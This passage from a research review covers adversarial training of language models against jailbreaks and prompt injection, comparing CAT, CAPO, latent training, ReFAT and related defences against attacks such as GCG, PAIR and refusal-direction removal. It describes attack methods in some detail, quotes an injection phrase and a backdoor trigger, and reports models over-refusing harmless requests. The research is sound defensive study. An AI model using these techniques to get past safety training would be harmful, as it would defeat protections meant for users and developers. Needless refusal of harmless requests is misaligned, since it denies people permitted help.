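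Two further attacks are more informative, because their prompts lie far outside any ball around the request. One puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the harmful question. CAT reduced its success rate from 100% to zero on Mistral and from 85% to zero on Phi-3, but it still succeeded on 42.5% of requests to R2D2. The other, a published attack adapted to each model, succeeded on every request to the undefended Phi-3 and on none to the CAT and CAPO versions. In these tests, robustness learned from small shifts of a short request extended to long and quite different text.

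The training could have helped for some other reason, such as the extra practice at refusing. To check this, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but no perturbation. GCG succeeded on one fewer request on one model and one more on the other. With a perturbation computed in one step instead of ten, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points on Gemma. In this recipe, the protection therefore comes from the perturbation, and a single-step one is enough.

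A defence can also look strong because training has damaged the gradient that attackers follow. Xhonneux and colleagues ruled this out by attacking the defended Gemma and Phi-3 models with embedding perturbations of unlimited size. The attack drove the loss to nearly zero on all of them, which showed that the gradient was intact. The models had become more resistant to text attacks but not to unlimited embedding perturbations.

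### Harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would also score zero in the table. The usual checks can miss excessive refusal because developers often run them without the chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, whereas the safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse most requests in a chat and still do well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

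Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the short, commanding style of HarmBench and sent them with the template in place. The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" and requests for bomb instructions, but explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please". The model had apparently learned to refuse a grammatical form that nearly all its harmful training examples shared.

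The CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of the same harmless requests, and politely rewording the harmful ones never got it to comply. This suggests that the embedding-trained model had learned to rely more on a request's content and less on its form. But the advantage varied across models and tests. CAT on Phi-3 answered only 65% of the harmless requests, and CAPO on Mistral 64%. On 5,700 MMLU questions asked through the chat template, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308, a much smaller gap than on the 40 requests.

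Conversation quality also fell. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades replies out of ten, Zephyr's score dropped from 7.28 to 5.51 after CAT, slightly below R2D2's 5.74. MMLU scores fell by at most 3.6 points.

The comparison with R2D2 also changes several things at once. R2D2 started from a base model with no chat training, while CAT started from a finished chat model, and the two methods use different away losses. The CAT recipe as a whole gave a better trade-off on Zephyr, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing suffixes with embedding perturbations.

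### A less favourable retest, and WARDEN

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, later retested CAT on a different set of 40 HarmBench requests. They used the publicly released weights where they existed, and also trained their own versions with the public code. The table gives GCG's success rate in percent.

| Model | Undefended | CAT, released weights | CAT, retrained |
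|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 77.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | not included | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5 | 30 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 |

In the retest, CAT still helped a great deal on the two models that began with little protection. It made no real difference on Llama 2, although GCG's success rate had fallen from 42.5% to 5% in the original test. The retrained Llama 3 failed on five more of the 40 requests than the undefended one, which could be chance. Readable attacks were much less successful than GCG, with human jailbreaks and AutoDAN succeeding on at most 5% of requests to any CAT model. The retest did not include PAIR, the attack that CAT had defended against least well in the original test.

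CAPO's results varied even more. The retrained Llama 2 resisted every attack in the set, while the retrained Mistral answered 67.5% of harmful requests that came with no attack, although CAPO had protected Mistral well in the original test. Training on embedding perturbations can therefore protect against text attacks, but a developer who follows the published recipe cannot count on getting the level of protection originally reported.

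WARDEN is an addition to CAT, CAPO and similar methods, which normally average the loss over all attacked requests in a batch. When the attack still succeeds on only a few requests, those requests can have little effect on the average. WARDEN instead weights each request in proportion to exp(loss / τ), so requests with higher losses count more, and a lower temperature τ strengthens this effect. With losses of 1, 1 and 3 and τ = 1, the third request gets 79% of the weight instead of a third. One variant recalculates τ at every step, within a limit on how far the weights may depart from equal ones.

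For CAPO on Mistral, this variant reduced the average success over four tests from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed nearly unchanged at 95%. On Zephyr, it reduced CAPO's average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so much of that gain may come from the model refusing more often. WARDEN makes better use of the perturbations that training already finds, without changing the attack that finds them. Zhang and colleagues state that this guarantees nothing against very different attacks.

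### Perturbing the hidden layers

The perturbation can also be applied to the activations of a hidden layer. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* for failures that the developer cannot foresee. They reason that hidden layers represent concepts in a compressed and abstract form, so a small change there might set off a harmful behaviour for which the developer has no example prompt. Their attack is designed only to make the desired answer less likely, not to produce a particular harmful one.

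*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted attack, which, like CAT's, makes a chosen harmful answer more likely. The perturbation covers only the positions of the request, because the attack and the training use different answers. In the jailbreak experiments, it acts on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, each with its own radius. An untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

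Sheshadri and colleagues compared the original Llama 3 8B with two versions, one trained on ordinary refusal examples and the other on both refusal examples and embedding and latent perturbations. Success rates are in percent.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
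| AutoPrompt (an earlier gradient-guided token search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Refusal training alone removed most of the vulnerability to GCG. In the control experiment by Xhonneux and colleagues, however, training without perturbations did not help, so how much the perturbations contribute depends on the losses, the data and the model. Their benefit here was clearest against PAIR. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, but adding perturbations made it less vulnerable than it had been before any of this training. The model lost 2.5 points on MMLU and still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

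The Llama 3 comparison has no version with embedding perturbations only, so it cannot show what the latent perturbations add. The Llama 2 experiments include one, and in them the combination gave the best average robustness, ahead of embedding perturbations alone and of R2D2. The combination needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, so pass counts overstate the time saved. This is presumably because GCG's many trial runs need no backward pass and fit well into large batches.

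The defended Llama 3 was not hard to fool with the right idea. Sheshadri and colleagues got it to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail by presenting the question as curiosity left over from a history lesson. Such a prompt has no strange tokens and hides little, but it makes the request more like one a chatbot might reasonably answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested carry-over to text more directly with backdoors, which are phrases that an attacker plants during training to switch the model to harmful behaviour. They tried to remove known backdoors from five models without using the trigger phrases. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", a safety score of the model's replies rose from −6.95 to −1.27 with DPO alone and to 2.78 with latent perturbations added. Without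 the trigger, the same model scored 3.92. Training in a continuous space had therefore almost neutralised a specific text trigger that it did not include.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, a 2025 follow-up, describes the method's purpose as exposing weaknesses without needing the inputs that trigger them. This also limits what the method's results can show about text in general. Success on five planted phrases does not show how the model will respond to an attacker who can search for new ones.

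### A contrary result from prompt injection

In the experiments so far, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else plants an instruction in material that the model reads for an honest user, such as an email or a web page containing the line "ignore your instructions and do this instead". The attack succeeds if the model follows the planted instruction. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, looked for an efficient way to train against such attacks and tried embedding perturbations before settling on text.

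The experimenters started with Llama 3.1 8B and a training set with injections written from fixed templates. In the baseline, DPO trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's real request over the answer to the injected one. For the embedding version, they inserted ten vectors into the injected text, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". Before each model update, five or ten optimisation steps adjusted the vectors to make the model follow the injection. The vectors went at random points in the injected text, between its sentences, or at its end. The two step counts and three placements give six variants.

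| Training | Attack steps | Successful injections, fixed templates | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text injections only | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at random points | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Vectors at random points | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
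| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

All six variants are far safer than the untrained model but less safe than the baseline trained without perturbations. More attack steps improved safety at every position but made the model less useful. In the worst case, the score fell from the untrained model's 46.5% to 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and from 82.9% to 69.7% on a test of school mathematics. Chen and colleagues dropped the idea, adding that real attackers in their setting supply text, not arbitrary embeddings.

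However, the test behind these numbers was weak because it used six fixed ways of placing an injection, similar to the templates in the training data. The baseline's 1.8% is therefore a poor guide to how it performs against an attacker who adapts to the model. When Chen and colleagues allowed up to 800 injections per example, a genetic search succeeded against the same baseline on 89.1% of examples and TAP on 84.6%. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached 95.1% with ten tries. The comparison of embedding variants did not include these attacks, so it cannot show whether the perturbations help where the baseline fails.

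The fixed test may well have missed such a benefit. Chen and colleagues later trained the same model, still with DPO, on text injections that PAIR had optimised against it, with 240 tries for each injection. On the fixed test, that model failed slightly more often than the baseline, at 2.3% against 1.8%. Under the genetic search, its failure rate fell from 89.1% to 29.2%. The fixed test alone would have made this defence look ineffective too. The loss of general ability is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the choice of attack.

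Several differences could explain why training on embedding perturbations worked better against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. The correct response to a jailbreak is nearly always the same short refusal, which a model can learn to produce across a wide region of inputs. Under prompt injection, the model has to ignore one part of the input and still do the user's task, so the right answer is different each time. Training with strong perturbations, which produce vectors that correspond to no text, may also damage the reading ability that the task requires.

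The perturbations also differed. CAT moves the embeddings already in the request and keeps each within a small radius, while the injection experiment added ten new vectors and limited them by the number of steps. The baselines also left unequal room for improvement. GCG broke most of the undefended chatbots on a large share of requests, but the text-trained injection model could improve by only 1.8 percentage points on the test used.

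The loss function may matter just as much. CAPO scores its frozen copy on the plain request. Standard DPO, which all six embedding variants used, scores the frozen copy on the input with the injection in it, so it ties the new model to the behaviour of an undefended model under attack. SecPO, the loss that gives the paper its name, uses only the clean input for the frozen copy, as CAPO does. In the experiments with optimised text injections, this change reduced the success of adaptive attacks by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Chen and colleagues report no version that combines SecPO with embedding perturbations, so their negative result applies to embedding training with standard DPO, which they themselves found poorly suited to the purpose.

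## Why would protection learned on embeddings carry over to text?

CAT trains a chatbot on small shifts of a request's embeddings, yet several of the resulting models also refused requests that used adversarial suffixes or long prompts. Training can't have covered these attacks directly, because they lie far outside the training region, which contains hardly any text besides the original request. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is a theorem about a much simpler model, in which training on shifted embeddings makes the model respond less to whatever an attacker changes. The other comes from measurements inside chatbots, where very different attacks appear to weaken the same internal signal.

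### A theorem about a simpler model

The first theoretical account comes from Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a linear transformer, a one-layer model that keeps the attention step, in which each position draws on the others, and leaves out the nonlinear steps. It does regression instead of language. A prompt contains N solved examples and one open question:

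(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q

Each x is a list of d₀ random numbers with covariance matrix Λ. Each answer y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. The model has to work out the answer for x_q from the examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning.

The model first multiplies each input x by an embedding matrix W, which turns its d₀ numbers into d. During training, an attacker shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε, and the model learns to keep its squared error low under the worst shift. Fu and Wang solve a simplified version of this problem that replaces the worst-case loss with a formula for an upper bound on it.

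The test attack changes the last M examples themselves, before the embedding step, each by up to ρ. Fu and Wang treat it as the counterpart of a jailbreak suffix. Write R for the robust risk, which is half the squared error under the worst such attack, averaged over prompts. Their Theorem 2 then gives

R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

Here σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches its input along perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. The O notation omits constants that depend on Λ. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers the bound. R measures an attack on the inputs, so training in the embedding space improves the guarantee in the input space.

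The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. With inputs of variance 1 and a large number of examples, the trained model's prediction is approximately

prediction = σ² / (σ² + ε²) · (average of xᵢyᵢ) · x_q

If an attacker alters some of the examples, the average changes, and the fraction in front of it determines how far the prediction moves. At σ = 1 and ε = 1 the fraction is one half, so the attacker moves the prediction half as far as without adversarial training. Unaltered examples also count only half as much, so in this model robustness and loss of accuracy have the same cause. Ridge regression shrinks estimates in the same way to stop them from following noise in the data.

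### How much the theorem explains

The bound gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Suppose all singular values are 1 and ε is 0.05, the value Fu and Wang use on real chatbots. Then ε⁴ is 0.00000625, and the denominator grows by about six parts in a million. The theorem's simplified form is partly to blame. In the proof, the denominator is

[σ_min(Γ_N Λ) · σ_min² + Tr(Λ) · ε²]²

where Tr(Λ) is the total variance of the inputs and Γ_N approaches Λ as the number of examples grows. With one input dimension of variance 1 and many examples, the same ε enlarges this denominator by 0.5%. With 4,096 such dimensions it enlarges it 126-fold. The scales don't map onto a chatbot either, since its token embeddings have their own typical length and its requests have no covariance matrix of this kind.

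Lowering an upper bound on the risk also doesn't necessarily lower the risk. The O(1) at the end of the theorem is Tr(Λ) in the proof, which is twice the risk of a model that ignores its prompt and always answers zero. So the theorem can't guarantee that the trained model does better than one that has learned nothing. The attack adds little to the bound. If the attacker moves 20 of 100 examples by a distance of 1, the term Mρ²/N² is 0.002, compared with the 1 that is there without any attack.

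Another gap in the proof is that it treats some terms of the training loss as constants, although they contain the embedding matrix W, which the model is also learning. The model could lower that loss by enlarging its embeddings, so that a shift of fixed size ε matters less. The theorem therefore compares different radii for a given W, but doesn't establish which W training would produce at each radius.

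The theorem's "input space" is continuous, whereas text consists of separate tokens. Fu and Wang connect the two by representing each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding, so the lookup table in a chatbot is also a linear map. With one-hot inputs, Llama 3 meets the theorem's requirement that d be no larger than d₀, since it has 4,096 embedding coordinates and 128,256 tokens. Two one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so an attacker with ρ = √2 could make any token swap. However, one-hot vectors don't follow the normal distribution that the proof assumes. The theorem's attacker also alters examples already in the prompt, while a real suffix adds new positions, and a complete rewording has no counterpart in the theorem.

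The result still shows that protection can carry over to text even when the training region contains no text. Its direction agrees with experiments on real models, where Xhonneux and colleagues found that a larger radius made Gemma more robust and less useful.

### ER-CAT

The theorem also favours embedding matrices with even singular values. Two singular values of 1 make the fraction (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴)/σ_min⁴ equal to 2. Values of 1.5 and 0.5 have the same average but make it 82. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss and call the result ER-CAT, for embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training:

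loss = CAT loss + β · Σ (σᵢ − average σ)²

The argument for the penalty is weaker than it appears from these numbers. When d equals d₀, ε is zero and W is invertible, W cancels out of Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model. Both matrices then give the same predictions and the same risk, although one bound is 41 times the other. At ε = 0.05, with two inputs of variance 1 and many examples, the predictions still differ by less than 2%. Most of the bound's dependence on singular values in this case comes from the steps used to derive it.

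Fu and Wang tested the method on six chatbots with 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG. Four of the six attacks append a 20-token suffix: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a gradient-based attack called AutoDAN (not the genetic algorithm of the same name). The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, a role-play template. The researchers sent each prompt five times and averaged the success rate over the replies. To measure usefulness, they had Llama 3 70B compare each chatbot's answers to ordinary questions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, with a 50% win rate meaning equal quality.

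The attack columns below average the six attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attacks, original | Attacks, CAT | Attacks, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
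| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT's protection carried over to text on all six models, but the training made them much less useful. On Mistral, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, while the model's win rate against the older model fell from 91% to 16%. Fu and Wang had already relaxed CAT's caps on the losses to preserve usefulness. With the original caps, Mistral's win rate was 12%.

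Averaging over five replies also makes the models look safer than they would be against a persistent user. GCG succeeded on 12.6% of tries against CAT's Vicuna, but 31% of requests got at least one harmful reply out of five.

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off between usefulness and robustness than CAT. It kept far more of Vicuna's usefulness and made Llama 2 clearly more robust. But no model improved on both averages. Gemma did slightly worse on both, and Llama 3.1 lost 16 points of win rate without becoming any more robust. The two methods also weight the adversarial loss differently, at 0.1 for ER-CAT and 0.5 for CAT, and a lower weight could preserve usefulness even without the singular values.

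As the strength of the penalty, β, increased from 0.2 to 1.0, GCG's success rate on Vicuna varied between 12% and 30% with no clear trend. Fu and Wang suspect that the optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the change in β. The penalty did make the singular values more even, though by less than they had hoped. These experiments are good evidence that CAT works against text attacks, but weak evidence that it works for the reason the theorem gives.

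### One signal behind many attacks

The second explanation starts from a discovery about how chatbots refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a simple calculation. Run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the internal activations for each group, and subtract:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

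The result is a direction in activation space. Removing it at every layer and token position made chatbots answer requests they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

If every jailbreak works by weakening this signal, then a model that learns to withstand one way of weakening it should also withstand others, whether the attacker uses text or embeddings. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested the premise on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They took successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human jailbreaks, and measured how each attack shifted the activations from those of the plain request. All four shifted them along r towards the harmless side, far more than chance would produce.

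An attack's shift only partly matches the reversed refusal direction. On Llama 3 and Mistral, the cosine between the two reaches roughly 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along that direction, so the attacks also change much else.

Yu and colleagues got stronger evidence by running the same successful jailbreaks with the signal reset to its average value on the original harmful requests. Nearly all the attacks stopped working, and the quality of the text didn't suffer. So these attacks require a low signal, although they may require other changes too.

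Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the direction comes close to the most damaging change an attacker could make to the activations. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length and found that it ranked near the top in the last few layers. This is an easy test, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions rarely has any particular effect. Comparing it with a vector found by gradient descent would have been a harder test.

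### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) uses this observation to build a defence. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from the activations during some of the training passes, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. Training also includes harmless conversations to keep the model useful. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recomputes the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

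ReFAT does not search for an attack, so it needs little compute. A training step takes on average 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT. Yu and colleagues state that ReFAT needs 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but their counts give a factor of about 1,000.

The table shows attack success rates in percent on 400 requests, averaged over three judges. In the last column, the attacker removes the refusal direction from the finished model.

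| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| Refusal examples only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| Refusal examples only | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |

ReFAT protected against GCG and PAIR although its training included neither adversarial text nor shifted embeddings. Training on the same refusal examples without removing the refusal direction did almost nothing against GCG, so the protection came from removing that direction during training. This is the best support for the idea that text and embedding attacks share a mechanism. Mistral originally answered 92.4% of harmless requests that sounded risky, compared with 88.4% after ReFAT and 83.6% after CAT.

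CAT made Mistral much harder to break with GCG, but removing the refusal direction still broke it on two thirds of requests (last column). CAT's version of Mistral therefore apparently still relied on the refusal signal. Its training may have made the signal harder to weaken from the input, whereas ReFAT taught the model to do without it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* describes a similar dependence in Llama 2 7B. After latent training, the model withstood refusal directions taken from other models better than before, but it was more vulnerable to its own direction than models with ordinary safety training or embedding training.

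The argument still lacks evidence that CAT's embedding shifts weaken the same signal as text attacks, because Yu and colleagues measured only four text attacks. The shifts plausibly do weaken it, since they are chosen to make a harmful answer likelier and weakening one direction is an easy way to do that. This would also fit the finding by Xhonneux and colleagues that a single gradient step gives a good enough perturbation for training.

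### More than one direction

Later work has challenged the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal, and found cones of them with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They then looked for directions that can be removed without changing the strength of the others anywhere in the network. Removing four of these together from Gemma 2 2B suppressed refusal more effectively than removing the original single direction.

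A text attack can use these alternatives. Wollschläger and colleagues modified GCG to also suppress a second, independent direction. The resulting suffixes did so, and they jailbroke the model on 36% of requests. The modified attack also kept GCG's usual goal, so the second direction may not account for every success. But if a defence is built around one direction, text attackers may have others to target.

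Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but 30% to 50% of the refusals on other grounds remained. This only slightly weakens the shared-signal account for jailbreaks, because they target safety refusals.

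*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. The harmfulness direction appears at the request, and the refusal direction appears just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A defence could then use the remaining harmfulness signal, and ReFAT may partly train a model to do this.

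*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) reports evidence against a universal jailbreak mechanism. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations whether a jailbreak would succeed, and tested each probe on a type of attack left out of its training. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below chance. The experiment didn't reveal a signature common to the different attacks, though attacks that begin differently could still converge on one refusal signal later in the network.

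The single direction may be a product of how developers train refusal. In a case study of a one-billion-parameter model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked easily removed refusals to training data in which the refusals begin with the same few words. More varied openings spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and made it harder to remove. CAT uses one fixed refusal sentence, so it might concentrate the signal in the same way, though Labunets didn't test CAT.

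Even so, targeting a single direction can help. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed a refusal direction at random layers and token positions during training, and reduced the success of six attacks by about 95% across four model families. They also tried updating the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found the result unstable and kept the original direction.

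### Where carry-over should fail

The two explanations lead to different expectations. In the linear model, protection weakens when the training radius is small compared with the embeddings, or when the attacker controls more of the prompt and can make larger changes to it. The attack's appearance has no effect of its own. Any protection also comes from giving less weight to the prompt, so performance should drop most on tasks that depend on close reading.

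If attacks share a refusal signal, protection should extend to any text that works by weakening that signal and fail against text that works some other way. Some of ReFAT's failures look like the second case. GCG still broke the ReFAT version of Llama 3 with suffixes that pushed the answer into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the requests they used to compute the refusal direction, which contained little language of that kind.

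Requests convincingly reworded to look harmless are harder to defend against. When training removes the refusal direction, other signs of harm remain in the activations, and the model can learn to use them. Rewording may remove those signs too, leaving the model no basis for refusing. This would help explain why CAT's protection is often weaker against reworded requests than against suffixes.

The shared-signal account doesn't cover prompt injection, because the right response to an injection isn't a refusal. That leaves no refusal signal for an attacker to weaken or for training to protect, so success against jailbreaks gives no reason to expect success against injections. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that all six embedding-trained versions resisted injections less well than the version trained on fixed text.

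## What does a failed text attack prove?

A text attack can fail because no text within the attacker's reach gets a harmful answer, or because such text exists and the search missed it. A low success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. If an embedding attack then breaks the same model, part of the difference between the two attacks' success rates may reflect how hard text is to search rather than the model's robustness to text.

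### Test cases with a known solution

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found a way to tell the two apart. Its results are now out of date because they predate GCG. The leading automatic text attacks at the time were ARCA, which swaps tokens one position at a time, and GBDA, which adjusts a probability for every token at every position. With 30 tokens to choose, ARCA made the chatbot Vicuna produce a given toxic phrase in at most 8% of trials, and GBDA in at most 1%.

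To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. They used GPT-2, a small, older model, because the method takes many trials. They put short token sequences in front of a fragment of Wikipedia text and recorded which token the model produced next. They tried every possible sequence, or a million random ones where there were too many. For example, GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" the likely continuation is a closing bracket. They used these rare continuations, which had a probability of about one in a million, as targets, and the attack had to find a sequence that produced each one.

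Brute force had already solved every puzzle, but the text attacks ARCA and GBDA solved only 11.1% and 3.1% of them. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Since these attacks miss most of the solutions known to exist, their failure against a chatbot can't show that no text attack would work.

Continuous attacks did far better. Some models accept images, which an encoder converts into vectors in the same space as the token embeddings. An attacker can adjust the pixels by gradient descent, which amounts to an embedding attack limited to the vectors that an image can produce. Carlini and colleagues tested four such systems and made each one produce the chosen toxic text every time. One of them, MiniGPT-4, places its image encoder in front of an unaltered Vicuna, the chatbot that had resisted ARCA in at least 92% of trials.

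The image result shows that some vectors could make the model produce harmful outputs, but not that any text could. Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better text attack would succeed. GCG confirmed that conjecture on Vicuna later that year.

A similar test is still hard for text attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that write new attack algorithms. The harmless training task is to find 15 tokens that make a model output ten random ones. A solution should exist, since an instruction to repeat the ten tokens would fit, but only one of the agents tested, GPT-5.5, found that strategy. Without that strategy, the best existing algorithm reached a loss of 1.41 on one model after 100 rounds of tuning. The agents' algorithms eventually reached about a tenth of that loss, using text that the older algorithms had missed.

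### Why rounding usually breaks an embedding attack

Embedding attacks find solutions easily, but converting a solution to text by replacing each vector with the nearest token usually stops it working. This loss of effect is called the discretisation gap.

With small perturbations, rounding gives back the original request. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that no tokens changed on any of its tasks.

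Free vectors have the opposite problem, because they can end up far from every token. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts one optimised vector in front of a mathematics problem. The aim is to keep a reasoning model generating text until it reaches its token limit, not to get a harmful answer. With the attack, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached its 4,000-token limit on all 50 problems tested, compared with 2% of them without it. When the researchers replaced the vector with its nearest token, the loss returned to about its level before optimisation.

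Zhang and colleagues tried to find vectors that would survive rounding by adding random noise during the search, so that only vectors that tolerated some change would work. The search still succeeded with noise of standard deviation 0.2 per coordinate, ten times the spread of the model's own embedding table. In 4,096 dimensions, such noise moves the vector by about 12.8, whereas a typical token embedding is only about 1.3 long. The rounded token still failed, probably because random noise barely changes the vector in the few directions that matter to the attack, while rounding changes it in all of them at once. The vector may also have grown very long, as unrestricted vectors did in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. The noise would then be small by comparison, and every token would be a poor approximation.

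Rounding every 300 steps and continuing from the rounded token didn't help either. The loss jumped at each rounding, and the jumps did not shrink over time. Zhang and colleagues then changed the model instead, overwriting the embedding of a rarely used token with their vector. Typing that token caused endless reasoning on every test problem in four models. This is a backdoor and not a text attack on the original model, but it shows that the vector failed as text only because no existing token had it as an embedding.

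If an attack fails once its optimised vectors are rounded to the nearest tokens, that is weak evidence that no text would work, because rounding tests only one candidate text. Each position could hold any token in the vocabulary, and the most effective one may not be the nearest to the optimised vector.

### Searching with the rounding in mind

Relaxation methods try to keep the continuous search close to real text from the start. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, replace the free vector at each position with a weighted mixture of tokens:

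vector at position i = Σ pᵢ(t) · E(t), summed over all tokens t, with weights pᵢ(t) ≥ 0 that add up to 1

A real token has one weight of 1 and the rest 0. After each gradient step, the method moves the weights to the nearest set that adds up to 1, which also sets many of them to exactly 0. A second correction limits how evenly the weights can be spread, measured by 1 − Σ p². Weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 score about 0.66, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.18 and a single token scores 0. In one example, the two corrections cut the candidates at each position from about 65,000 tokens to ten.

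That still leaves 10²⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The method therefore rounds the mixture at every step, measures the loss on the resulting text, and keeps the best text seen so far. This lets the continuous search succeed if it passes near a good suffix, even if it ends elsewhere. After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, its attack success rate was 87%, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, which also relaxes tokens into probabilities. These rates are based on checking for refusal phrases, which is a lenient test. Geisler and colleagues concede that effective text still appears much harder to find than an effective mixture.

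Regularised relaxation, from Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, keeps the free vectors and adds a penalty for distance from the average token embedding ē:

loss = −log P(y | E(x) followed by e) + (λ/2) · Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

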